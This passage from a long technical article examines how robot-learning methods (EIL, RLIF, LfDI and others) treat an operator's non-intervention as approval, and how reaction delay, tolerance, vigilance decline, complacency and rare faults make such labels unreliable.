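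An operator who waits to see whether the tilted carton settles is tolerating the tilt only conditionally. If the carton settles, nobody takes over, and the log contains a fault and a recovery, neither of them marked. If it doesn't settle, the operator takes over, and the same steps were a delay before the takeover.

### Opposite labels for the same action

Suppose two operators, Ana and Ben, supervise the same arm, and both are attentive and prompt. Ana takes over when a carton is about to land more than 2 centimeters from its mark, and Ben when it is about to land more than 5 centimeters away. The arm begins to lower a carton 3 centimeters off. Ana takes over, so EIL labels the lowering motion "bad". Ben leaves the arm alone, so EIL labels the same motion in the same state "good enough".

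Merging their logs doesn't average the two opinions. With EIL's boundary at 0, n "good enough" labels and m "bad" labels on one step add up to a loss of

$$n\max(0,Q) + m\max(0,-Q)$$

Any score above 0 violates the first group of labels and any score below 0 violates the second, so the loss is lowest at exactly 0 whenever both groups have at least one member. If Q is flexible enough to fit the step separately, a motion that one operator in a hundred interrupted gets the same score as a motion that half of them interrupted. RLIF does preserve the proportion, because its average reward for the step is −0.01 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. But it still gives Ben's inaction the maximum reward, although he may have preferred the carton on its mark.

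One way around the conflict is to train a policy for each person. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues have users intervene when a household robot goes against their own expectations. The robot then learns a feature that describes the failure and adjusts its policy to that user. In an experiment with 48 participants, the added features improved the robot's performance and people's ratings of workload, usability and trust. Ana's and Ben's logs would then no longer conflict, but Ben's still wouldn't show whether he minded the 3 centimeters.

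### Dissatisfaction too mild for a takeover

Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, gives an example of tolerance. A person is making pizza while a robot passes the ingredients, and the person can press a "good job" or a "bad job" button. The person likes the pepperoni under the cheese, but the robot hands over the cheese first. The error may not seem serious enough for the "bad job" button, so the person rolls their eyes and puts an ingredient aside. A robot that learns only from the buttons gets no signal to change the order next time.

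Candon notes that explicit feedback takes mental effort, interrupts the work and distracts people from their own task. People also tend to give less of it as an interaction goes on. Taking over a robot arm usually takes more effort than pressing a button, so operators probably tolerate a wider range of faults than the pizza maker does. MILE includes this effort in its takeover cost. Candon instead plans to combine the button presses with what people do and how they react, but the 2025 paper describes work in progress and has no results for the combined method.

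In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a program could learn from facial reactions alone. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. Their pay rose by $6 when it picked up a passenger, fell by $1 when it hit a roadblock, and fell by $5 when it hit a parked car. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, so nobody was deliberately teaching the taxi. A neural network then learned to use the viewer's facial movements and head motion to predict which of the three events had occurred.

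The network worked moderately well. Ten new viewers watched a taxi that updated its estimates of the rewards from their live reactions, and in nine cases it earned more than a random policy would. Cui and colleagues also applied the taxi data to a robot arm that sorted cans for recycling. They ranked eight arm motions by how positive the viewers' reactions were, and the correlation with the true ranking was 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1. Eight motions is a small test, but the result suggests that some of what the network learned carries over between tasks.

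A frown without a takeover would be good evidence against approval. It would be less useful for telling whether the operator was tolerating the fault or was late to intervene, because that depends on how serious the fault seemed to the operator. In the taxi data, individual gestures followed much the same pattern around the $1 and $5 losses. Smiles were common but didn't reliably accompany either good or bad events.

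Reactions also varied in timing, tending to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. At 30 steps per second, that 6.4-second span covers 192 steps, nearly twice the length of the shelf run, so the bad grip couldn't be identified from the timing of a frown. At two steps per second, it covers about 13 steps, which would narrow the search considerably.

People also differ in how much they show their reactions. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) reports frowns and averted gazes after a robot's errors, but with noticeable differences in expressiveness and some behavior that mixed positive and negative signs. The viewers in the taxi study could only watch. An operator with a hand on the controls might express displeasure by taking over, or might be concentrating too hard to show any.

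### What prompts a takeover

For their pilot study, Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited eight people who had experience of controlling robots remotely. For each of the three simulated tasks, the researchers separately trained a reference policy, which gave them two measures. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of an action, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of a situation if the robot acts well from then on. They used these to compare two possible triggers:

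$$\frac{Q^*(s_t,a_\pi)}{Q^*(s_t,a^*)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$$

The ratio on the left, which compares the robot's current action $a_\pi$ with the best one, $a^*$, was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. The difference on the right, which measures progress over the last k steps, was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task.

Part of this contrast follows from the discounting. With a discount of 0.99, a situation n steps from the end has a value of $0.99^n$. Suppose the arm is 40 steps from the end and hovers for ten steps. Each hovering action delays the finish by one step, so the ratio of its value to the best action's is 0.99, and a rule based on single actions would hardly detect it. Over the ten steps, though, the value stays at 0.669 when it should have risen to 0.740. The ratio drops noticeably only when a single action does lasting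 damage. The off-center grip, which added ten steps, would have a ratio of about 0.90. The finding therefore doesn't show that people overlook serious single errors, which may have been rare in these tasks.

According to an appendix, the participants intervened when they judged the robot's behavior unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the researchers told them to do this, the link between stalled progress and takeovers is partly a result of those instructions.

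Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a model of the operator:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{stall}} & \text{if } V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta \\ p_{\text{other}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They set the two probabilities from how often people intervened, and searched for the horizon k (up to 32 steps) and the progress threshold δ that best predicted the takeovers. All participants and tasks share one setting, so the model cannot represent differences like the one between Ana and Ben.

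The table compares the rule's predictions with those of two other rules, using data left out of the fitting. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that people made, and recall is the share of people's interventions that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

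Progress is the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its alarms are false. These numbers also show roughly how much non-intervention reveals about progress. The random rule's precision implies that people intervened at about 8.4 percent of all steps, so the progress rule must flag about 29 percent of steps as stalled, with people intervening at 17.5 percent of those and 4.6 percent of the rest. Of the steps where people did not intervene, about 26 percent were stalled, compared with 29 percent of all steps, so a single step without intervention is very weak evidence that the robot was making progress.

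The progress model is more useful for testing learning methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their final success with four human operators, then repeated the comparison with simulated operators. Of the three rules used to simulate operators, only the progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly. HG-DAgger looked better with simulated operators who reacted to single poor actions than it had with people. The value-based operator in RLIF's experiments follows this kind of rule, so RLIF's results may not show how the methods would rank with human operators.

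Labeling a log with the model requires $V^*$, which comes from a policy that has already learned the task. The model also doesn't distinguish patience from slow reactions, since progress stalls before the takeover in both cases.

### Why no fixed window fits a variable delay

EIL's window allows for a delay, but it is the right length only if the delay is always the same. In the shelf run, a 15-step window left steps 50 to 65 wrongly marked as approved. A 31-step window would cover the whole fault, but it would also apply to every other takeover in the log.

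Let L be the length of the window and D the number of bad steps before a takeover. If the bad steps run without a break up to the takeover, the number of wrong labels is |L − D|. They are false approvals when the window is too short and good steps labeled "bad" when it is too long. Suppose that half of an operator's takeovers come after 5 bad steps and half after 31. For each pair of takeovers, one quick and one slow, the wrong labels are:

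| Window | False approvals | Good steps labeled "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| 15 steps | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| 31 steps | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 40 steps | 0 | 44 | 44 |

Any window from 5 to 31 steps gives the same total error, because lengthening it within that range reduces one kind of error and increases the other by the same amount. In general, the total is lowest when the window equals the median delay, and it is zero only if all the delays are equal.

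Schwager and colleagues borrowed EIL's window for their driving function because drivers take time to react. They count states as bad from shortly before a takeover until shortly before the driver hands back control, since the recovery also passes through undesirable states. This corrects both the start and the end of the episode, but the start still depends on an assumed delay.

### Moving the correction back in time

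Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, included the reaction delay in their model of the expert. The expert takes over at time t if

$$p_c(s_{t-k^*},\,a_{t-k^*}) > 1-\delta_c$$

where $p_c$ is the chance of a catastrophe as the expert perceives it, $1-\delta_c$ is the level at which the expert acts, and $k^*$ is the unknown delay. A takeover is thus a response to something the robot did $k^*$ steps earlier. In a series of seven images from their driving simulator, the car is out of its lane in the first, but the expert doesn't intervene until the fourth.

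To compensate for late takeovers, Bi and colleagues rewrite the actions that came just before them, a method they call Backtracking. The learner keeps the last M steps in a queue. When the expert takes over, the learner replaces the recorded actions with values between the action M steps ago and the expert's first action. For example, if M is 4, the car was steering straight ahead (0) four steps ago, and the expert turns the wheel to 0.8, then with even spacing the three steps in between become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The policy then learns to begin the turn before the expert stepped in. Backtracking discards most of the other steps in which the expert did not intervene.

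Bi and colleagues also split the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts a sub-goal, a compact description of what the camera should see k steps later, and the lower level chooses the steering and braking to get there. A late takeover changes the car's path for a moment, but about a second later the car is usually back where it would have been. A distant sub-goal is therefore less affected by the delay, but harder to steer toward. They tried values of k from 1 to 15 at four images per second, and 5 (1.25 seconds) worked best.

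In simulated city traffic, Backtracking and sub-goals together let the car drive longer and farther without intervention than the alternatives. Behavior cloning on all the data, including the uninterrupted steps, improved for a few rounds and then stalled, which is some evidence against copying whatever the expert didn't interrupt.

Backtracking suits steering because the midpoint between two steering angles is also a sensible angle. At the shelf, a command halfway between carrying the carton forward and letting go to regrip it might well drop the carton. The method also assumes that the action M steps back was good. With M at 15, it would start from step 66, when the carton was already tilting. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting is a heuristic and hope to replace it with something more principled.

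### Asking the operator how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues don't assume a fixed delay. In their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the operator adds up the robot's errors over a recent window of w steps and takes over when the total passes a threshold α:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Here $c^*$ is the cost the operator assigns to a step, and an example in the paper uses w = 30. One serious error can exceed the threshold immediately, while small errors have to add up first.

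Suppose each step of the shelf run from step 50 onward costs 0.1. For an operator with α = 1, the total reaches 1.1 at step 60, so the operator takes over at step 61. With α = 3, the total reaches 3.1 at step 80, and the operator takes over at step 81, as in the example. With α = 3.5, the operator never takes over, because the sum covers only 31 steps and can't exceed 3.1.

The model therefore uses the same number for tolerance and lateness. Zhu and colleagues describe a high α as typical of a distracted expert, but an attentive expert who doesn't much mind a tilted carton would behave the same way. In practice, they observed that the expert sometimes didn't react in time, sometimes may have waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash.

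Since the log doesn't contain α, LfDI asks for it. After each takeover, the operator chooses one of four levels:

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | A mistake that would cause a crash within 10 steps, a substantial slowdown, or a clear missed opportunity |
| 3 | A critical state in which the run will end unless the operator acts at once |
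| 4 | The car has crashed, or the operator can no longer prevent the run from ending |

The operator can also respond after all the driving is finished. LfDI can add runs that nobody supervised, and it assigns level 4 to those that end in a crash or other failure.

LfDI uses the levels to compare stretches of driving. Suppose that segment i ended in a takeover at level $\alpha_i$, and that segment j passed without one at level $\alpha_j$. If $\alpha_i$ is at least as high as $\alpha_j$, then

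$$\text{cost}(i) > \alpha_i \ge \alpha_j \ge \text{cost}(j)$$

so segment i was worse. If $\alpha_i$ is lower, LfDI draws no conclusion, because the more patient operator might have let segment i pass too. Non-intervention still counts as evidence here, but only that the total cost of a stretch stayed below a particular level of patience.

A neural network learns a cost for each step so that the worse segment gets the higher total, C. The predicted probability that segment i is worse is

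$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

With totals of 3 and 1, this is 88 percent. Individual steps within a segment have no labels. A sound reach for a carton appears in segments with and without takeovers, so if the network gave it a high cost, it would get many comparisons wrong. A tilting carton appears mostly before takeovers, so the network can give it a high cost. With enough runs, LfDI could in principle identify the bad grip at step 50 without penalizing the good steps around it.

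The comparisons alone don't constrain the costs enough. Zhu and colleagues therefore add random noise to the expert's own actions and train the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy then learns to imitate the expert's corrections and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else.

The operator states an attentiveness level only after a takeover, which leaves a gap for uninterrupted segments. Their $\alpha_j$ presumably comes from the target level that the researchers give the operator for each run. If the operator was less attentive than the target, segment j would look better than it was.

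### How the methods did with late takeovers

Human experts supervised the car in three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL, adapted | 100 | 30 | 44 |
| HG-DAgger | 85 | 36 | 45 |
| LfDI | 34 | 24 | 40 |

Zhu and colleagues had to adapt EIL's labels. They tried marking the last 5 or the last 30 steps before a takeover as bad. Labeling everything else good worked poorly, and so did labeling all 30 steps bad, which they attribute to a mixture of good and bad steps in the window. They finally labeled as good only the steps outside the 30-step window. Their results are for this adapted version of EIL and might not hold for the original.

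On Highway, the adapted EIL also drove faster than HG-DAgger and LfDI. Zhu and colleagues explain that late takeovers leave risky driving labeled as good, which makes the learned costs too optimistic. But on Roundabout, EIL had fewer failures than HG-DAgger, which ignores the uninterrupted steps. The gap was 6 percentage points, about as large as the variation in each method's results, and both methods completed the task in 61 percent of runs. Late takeovers can evidently make implicit approval much worse than ignoring non-intervention, but they don't always.

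LfDI's advantage was also largest on Highway, where it had more than 2,200 interventions to learn from. Replacing the operator's stated levels with the target levels raised its failure rate there from 34 to 58 percent. LfDI still did better than HG-DAgger with these rough levels, but much of the benefit evidently comes from asking the operator. Without the noisy-action training, LfDI failed in 99 percent of runs, so the comparisons between segments were not enough alone.

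Delay also makes the corrections less useful. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid, using equally large sets of corrections with different delays. The expert was a program, so its timing was precise and its corrections were good. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones, so methods that discard the uninterrupted steps still depend on operators intervening promptly.

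### Thresholds that change with trust

Zhu and colleagues begin training with a low target level and raise it after a fixed number of takeovers. They assume that as a policy improves, people come to trust it, pay less attention and let it try to recover from small errors. Spencer and colleagues' test of different thresholds in EIL doesn't cover such a change, because each simulated expert kept the same threshold throughout.

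Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed colored shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm toward the right hole whenever they saw fit. Each supervised 64 placements by either a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75 percent of them unaided, or an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25 percent. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later than the incompetent one, but found the reverse.

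People corrected the competent robot about one second earlier than the incompetent one, on movements of around 14 seconds, unless the arm's path disguised its destination. They missed 2.8 percent of the competent robot's failures, compared with 11.3 percent of the incompetent one's. They made unnecessary corrections in 9.8 percent of the competent robot's successes and 2.0 percent of the incompetent one's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and react to any sign of a mistake, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

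These rates imply that about a quarter of the incompetent robot's uncorrected placements were failures, compared with about 1 percent for the competent robot. The incompetent robot would have failed 48 of 64 placements without intervention, and participants let about 5 of those failures pass, along with nearly all of the 16 successes. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1 percent for the incompetent robot and 7.1 percent for the competent one, and they advise treating a lack of correction as a less reliable endorsement when the robot is competent. Those two figures don't fit the paper's other rates, which support the opposite advice.

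The study doesn't establish how one operator's threshold changes over time, because each person saw a robot of constant ability. Participants missed fewer corrections in the second half of the session, so they didn't seem to grow complacent. But they supervised only 64 placements and believed their pay depended on the robot's success. Someone who watches a reliable robot for weeks might behave differently.

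If operators become more lenient as the robot improves, false approvals are concentrated late in training, when there are fewer faults to miss. If operators become stricter, as the results of Wang and colleagues suggest, their labels are most lenient in the early rounds, when the robot makes the most faults. A method like EIL that pools all rounds would then train every later policy on many false approvals.

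LfDI can handle a change in either direction as long as the stated levels keep the same meaning. Levels 3 and 4 refer to a run that is about to end or can't be saved, so their meaning is fairly stable. Level 1 is a "minor mistake", and what counts as minor may change as people come to expect more of the robot.

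## Whether the operator was paying attention

An operator's tolerance threshold affects the log only if the operator notices the fault. If Ana is looking at another robot, her log has the same empty field as Ben's, even though he is more lenient. The chance that she notices in time, which is part of p in the false-approval formula, can change during a shift and as the robot improves.

### The decline during a watch

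During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why trained radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer that moved one step each second around a blank dial, and they had to report whenever it skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, which means only 1 percent of the movements needed a response.

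*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written for a study of tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour of a two-hour session and more gradually over the rest. Psychologists call this loss the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the decrement was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

The size of the loss depends on the task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found a small loss for stationary signals and a larger one for moving signals. He attributed the larger loss to eye fatigue on top of failing attention. A robot arm moves, so the larger loss may be the relevant one, but Teichner left out tasks in which people had to search a scene. He also complained that few studies had properly measured how well people detected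 the signal before the watch began.

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviewed behavioral, neural and questionnaire evidence and concluded that watching for rare events is demanding, though researchers used to blame the decrement on boredom. Such watching reduces people's engagement and increases their distress, more so when the task is difficult. Supervising a robot for two hours is therefore demanding even if the robot never needs help.

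### Stricter judgment or absent attention

A drop in detections doesn't show that people see less well. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell a fault from normal behavior, from their criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they report one. Sensitivity is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z is the inverse of the function Φ in MILE's takeover model. The hit rate is the share of faults the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal events they wrongly report.

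The numbers in this table are invented. The second and third operators catch the same share of faults, for different reasons.

| Operator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the shift | 85% | 2.0% | 3.09 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 75% | 1.0% | 3.00 |
| Later, looking away 12% of the time | 75% | 1.8% | 2.77 |

The operator with the stricter criterion can still tell good grips from bad ones almost as well as before, but now wants clearer evidence before taking over. The operator who looks away forms no judgment about the grips they miss.

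Many experiments support the first explanation. Hits and false alarms often fall together while d′ stays about the same, possibly because people learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to decline mainly in demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. However, Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out in *The vigilance decrement* that someone who stops attending for part of a watch also produces fewer hits and false alarms. Such lapses are hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

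A developer would have the same difficulty with a takeover log. Over 900 good grips, the second operator in the table makes 9 needless takeovers and the third makes about 16. To see even that difference, the developer would need to know which takeovers were needless. Telling the two operators apart matters for implicit approval because the second has at least judged the grip and found it not clearly bad.

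### Reliable machines and rare faults

Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor a machine when it works automatically. It depends on what the operator has come to expect of the machine, unlike the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on watch. An operator who trusts a robot can therefore be complacent in the first minute of a shift, and a rest break gives them no reason to check it more often.

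*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists task complexity and variation in the machine's reliability among the influences on complacency. It also reports that occasionally giving control back to the operator can prevent complacency.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets because they are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

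People miss the rarest targets much more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analyzed millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A person who is good at finding faults in general can evidently still miss most faults of a particular kind.

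In the Clock Test, a skip of the pointer is over in a moment, whereas in search experiments a screener's image stays on display until the screener moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes. A robot's faults can be brief or lasting. The gripper closes off-center in an instant, but the carton then tilts for 30 steps.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, attributes the misses to a stricter criterion for reporting a target and to people giving up each search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of searches and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

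*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) gives a less worrying explanation. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "absent" quickly, and many misses are slips that they catch if they can correct their last answer. Robot operators don't answer "no fault" after every step, so this kind of slip may not affect them much. They can also change their minds while the carton is still tilting.

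### What changes as the robot learns

A learning robot can create all of these conditions as it improves. Each round of training removes some faults, so the operator waits longer between faults and has more reason to trust the robot. The phone-packaging policy trained on 96 robots eventually failed in only 1.7 percent of attempts. That is close to the rate in Wolfe and colleagues' study, where searchers missed 30 percent of targets when targets appeared in 1 percent of searches. Developers may then ask the operator to watch more robots.

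This argument combines results from experiments with clocks and still images, and some findings count against it. Wang and colleagues' participants missed a smaller share of failures with the competent robot than with the incompetent one, which is good evidence that competence alone needn't make people careless during a short session. But the competent robot would still have failed in a quarter of its placements, so the study doesn't test what happens when a robot fails once in a hundred attempts.

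An operator's early experience may also help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the later signal rate. Operators who supervise a robot from its first rounds, when it makes many mistakes, get this kind of training, but a replacement who arrives once the robot is reliable doesn't.

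Rare failures might even make some operators stricter. Cox compares the low-prevalence effect with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of a target as clear examples become scarce. An operator who no longer sees dropped cartons might start interrupting the robot over slightly crooked ones. Those takeovers would be needless by the operator's earlier standard, whereas the low-prevalence effect makes operators miss failures that need a takeover.

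The evidence on watching several robots is mixed too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one experiment in which people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. Watching more screens doesn't always make attention fade faster, but the detection rate can be low even when it is steady.

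With several robots, a fault may also come and go while the operator is looking elsewhere. Assume that an operator looks at four robots in turn for two seconds each, so that a full round takes eight seconds. If the carton's 31 bad steps last one second, some part of them falls within the operator's two-second look at that robot in only

$$\frac{2+1}{8} = 37.5\%$$

of cases. If the same steps last fifteen seconds, the operator is certain to look at the robot during the fault. This puts an upper limit on detection, because a person can look at a tilted carton without noticing the tilt.

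### What studies of robot operators measured

Eye tracking can show where an operator looked. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded the gaze of people watching videos of two robots, each filmed by three cameras. The software logged which of the six views each person was looking at and ignored glances shorter than a tenth of a second. Afterwards, participants replayed some of their own gaze shifts and explained them. The patterns varied from person to person.

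Zhou and colleagues were interested in what draws an operator's attention, not in how many faults operators miss. They cite a model in which people look at a place because it stands out, because they expect something to happen there, because it matters, or because looking takes little effort. Complacency could plausibly work through expectation, since an operator who expects nothing to go wrong with a robot would look at its screen less often.

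The timing of takeovers is a poor substitute for gaze data for judging attention. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot that explored tunnels and got stuck. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened, so the differences in timing came from the people. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users. The researchers suggest that people who knew how such robots behave waited longer to let the robot free itself.

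A developer who took slow takeovers as a sign of inattention would therefore have trusted the novices more. Only five participants were experienced, and each person could intervene only once per run, which may have encouraged some to wait. Still, the result is a good reason not to estimate attention from delay alone.

People may not know that they have missed something. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people who oversaw an AI agent's work, some of which contained defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the previous round's results didn't correct their confidence. So asking operators at the end of a shift whether they were paying attention would probably reveal little.

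### Labels from the first and last half hour

Suppose a robot grips 1,000 cartons in each half hour of a two-hour shift, and 100 of those grips are bad. The operator takes over in 85 percent of the bad grips in the first half hour and 75 percent in the last, and in 2 percent of the good grips. The 10-point decline comes from Mackworth's result, which doesn't include a starting rate. The 85 percent, the fault rate and the rate of needless takeovers are assumptions. The example ignores the slower decline that follows the initial drop.

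The table counts whole grips because the Clock Test measured detection per event, not per time step. The last column is (1 − f)/(1 − p), the factor by which the absence of a takeover multiplies the odds that a grip was good.

| Period | Detection rate p | Bad grips that pass | False approvals among uninterrupted grips | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 85% | 15 of 100 | 1.7% | 6.5 |
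| Last half hour | 75% | 25 of 100 | 2.8% | 3.9 |

The late labels contain about two-thirds more false approvals. If the operator's criterion has become stricter and needless takeovers have dropped to 1 percent, the share of false approvals stays close to 2.8 percent, but about 89 percent of takeovers are now responses to a real fault, up from 83 percent at the start. So a takeover late in a shift can be stronger evidence of a fault, even though the absence of one is weaker evidence of approval.

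Rare faults can do more damage to the training data than a long shift. If 10 of 1,000 grips are bad, an operator would miss 3 of them at Wolfe and colleagues' detection rate for rare targets, compared with 0.7 at their rate for common ones. Only about 0.3 percent of the uninterrupted grips would be false approvals, but the learner would have just ten examples of a bad grip, three of them labeled as good. These rates come from searches of still images, so they are a rough guide to supervising a robot.

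Suppose the operator either takes over right after a bad grip or misses it. RLIF's average reward for the grip is then minus the detection rate, which is −0.85 early in the shift, −0.75 late in the shift, and −0.27 for a fault that people catch as rarely as the rarest items in Mitroff and Biggs's game. RLIF's penalty therefore shrinks as detection falls, whereas EIL gives a missed grip as much weight as one the operator watched closely.

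### Keeping the operator alert

Shorter shifts have the most direct support. In one version of Mackworth's experiment, people worked for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them, and their performance recovered fully after the break. In another experiment, which Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Such pauses would cost a robotics company much less than doubling its number of operators. With either arrangement, though, the company still wouldn't know how many faults the operator misses, and faults would be just as rare.

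Prompts have had less consistent results. Mackworth had some people wait for a telephone message while they watched the clock. When the message came after an hour, urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. But waiting for the call had lowered their performance overall, and telling another group to be especially alert during a supposed danger period had no effect. Klein and Feltmate conclude that interruptions and feedback on performance help, but urging people to do better doesn't. The telephone message interrupted people as well as encouraging them, so the improvement can't be credited to the encouragement.

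A prompt that requires an answer could also provide some information about attention. In the experiment with 30-second interruptions, people watched a clock for double steps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. They were best at detecting the steps and avoiding false reports when they responded quickly to the light. A robot interface could also record reaction times and give less weight to non-intervention when the operator is slow to respond. But a developer would need to measure how reaction times relate to detection rates.

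Giving the operator control at planned intervals may counter complacency, and it produces new demonstrations for methods such as HG-DAgger. These takeovers have to be marked as planned in the log, because RLIF would otherwise penalize the robot's actions just before them.

Gaze monitoring is most useful for finding steps that nobody watched. If the operator was looking at another robot throughout a grip, the learner can drop that grip's "good enough" label. If the operator was looking at the grip, the learner still can't safely infer approval, since people's minds wander while their eyes are on the screen. Zhou and colleagues also note that eye tracking alone can't determine why a person's gaze moved. Eye tracking can measure the share of faults that the operator had a chance to see, but not the share they noticed.

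### Planting faults to measure detection

Of these remedies, only planted faults give a detection rate directly, because the developer knows about every planted fault, including those that don't prompt the operator to take over. Airport X-ray systems insert images of threats into scans of real bags and record whether the screener reports them. Similarly, a remote robot operator's screen could show a recording of a bad grip instead of the live view, with the controls disconnected from the real arm while it plays.

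Suppose that the operator catches 75 percent of the planted grips and that a review of the real takeovers finds that 75 responded to real faults. If real and planted faults are equally easy to notice, the robot made

$$\frac{75}{0.75} = 100$$

bad grips, and 25 of them passed as approved. If the operator notices only half of the real faults because they are subtler than the planted ones, there were 150 bad grips and 75 passed. The estimate shows how many false approvals the log contains but not which ones they are, so a training method would have to lower the weight of all the uninterrupted grips from that period.

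Measuring an operator's catch rate precisely takes many planted faults. If an operator catches 30 out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be between about 60 and 86 percent. Reliably distinguishing 85 percent from 75 percent would take about 250 planted faults in each half hour, so a developer would have to combine data from many shifts. The measured rate would also apply only to the kinds of fault planted. Mitroff and Biggs's players could have scored excellently on common items and still missed most of the rarest ones.

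Planting faults may also make the operator more vigilant, because faults become more common. Adding 40 planted faults to 1,000 grips that contain 10 real ones raises the fault rate from 1 percent to almost 5 percent. The extra vigilance is useful while it lasts, but the measured detection rate would then be too high for any shift without planted faults.

Planting known targets has had limited success in improving detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback, placed among the ordinary searches, raised detection, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over double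 screening. This leaves open whether known cases help a person who screens alone, which is closer to the position of most robot operators.

The benefit of a visible fault may also be brief. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If robot operators react the same way, a planted fault would make them check the next grip carefully but would have little effect on how they check the hundreds that follow.

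## What a remote operator cannot see

An operator who watches every step and intervenes at every fault they notice can still miss one that the interface doesn't show. Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007) warn in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* that operators can be less aware of a robot's surroundings because they are somewhere else.

Most measurements of this problem come from people who steer a robot. They are still relevant to supervisors, who mostly watch, because a supervisor using the same interface has the same trouble judging distance or force.

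### Views, depth and frame rate

A camera shows only part of a scene. In *Human-Robot Interface*, Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006) describe a search robot at the World Trade Center that got stuck on a metal rod. Its operator couldn't tell from the video what was wrong.

A robot arm often blocks its operator's view. In *ViewVR* (2025), people who controlled an arm through a headset succeeded in 63 percent of attempts with a fixed head camera and 78 percent with a movable one. The fixed camera had every object in its field of view, but the robot's joints often blocked part of the picture. The movable camera took more mental effort, and some participants got motion sickness.

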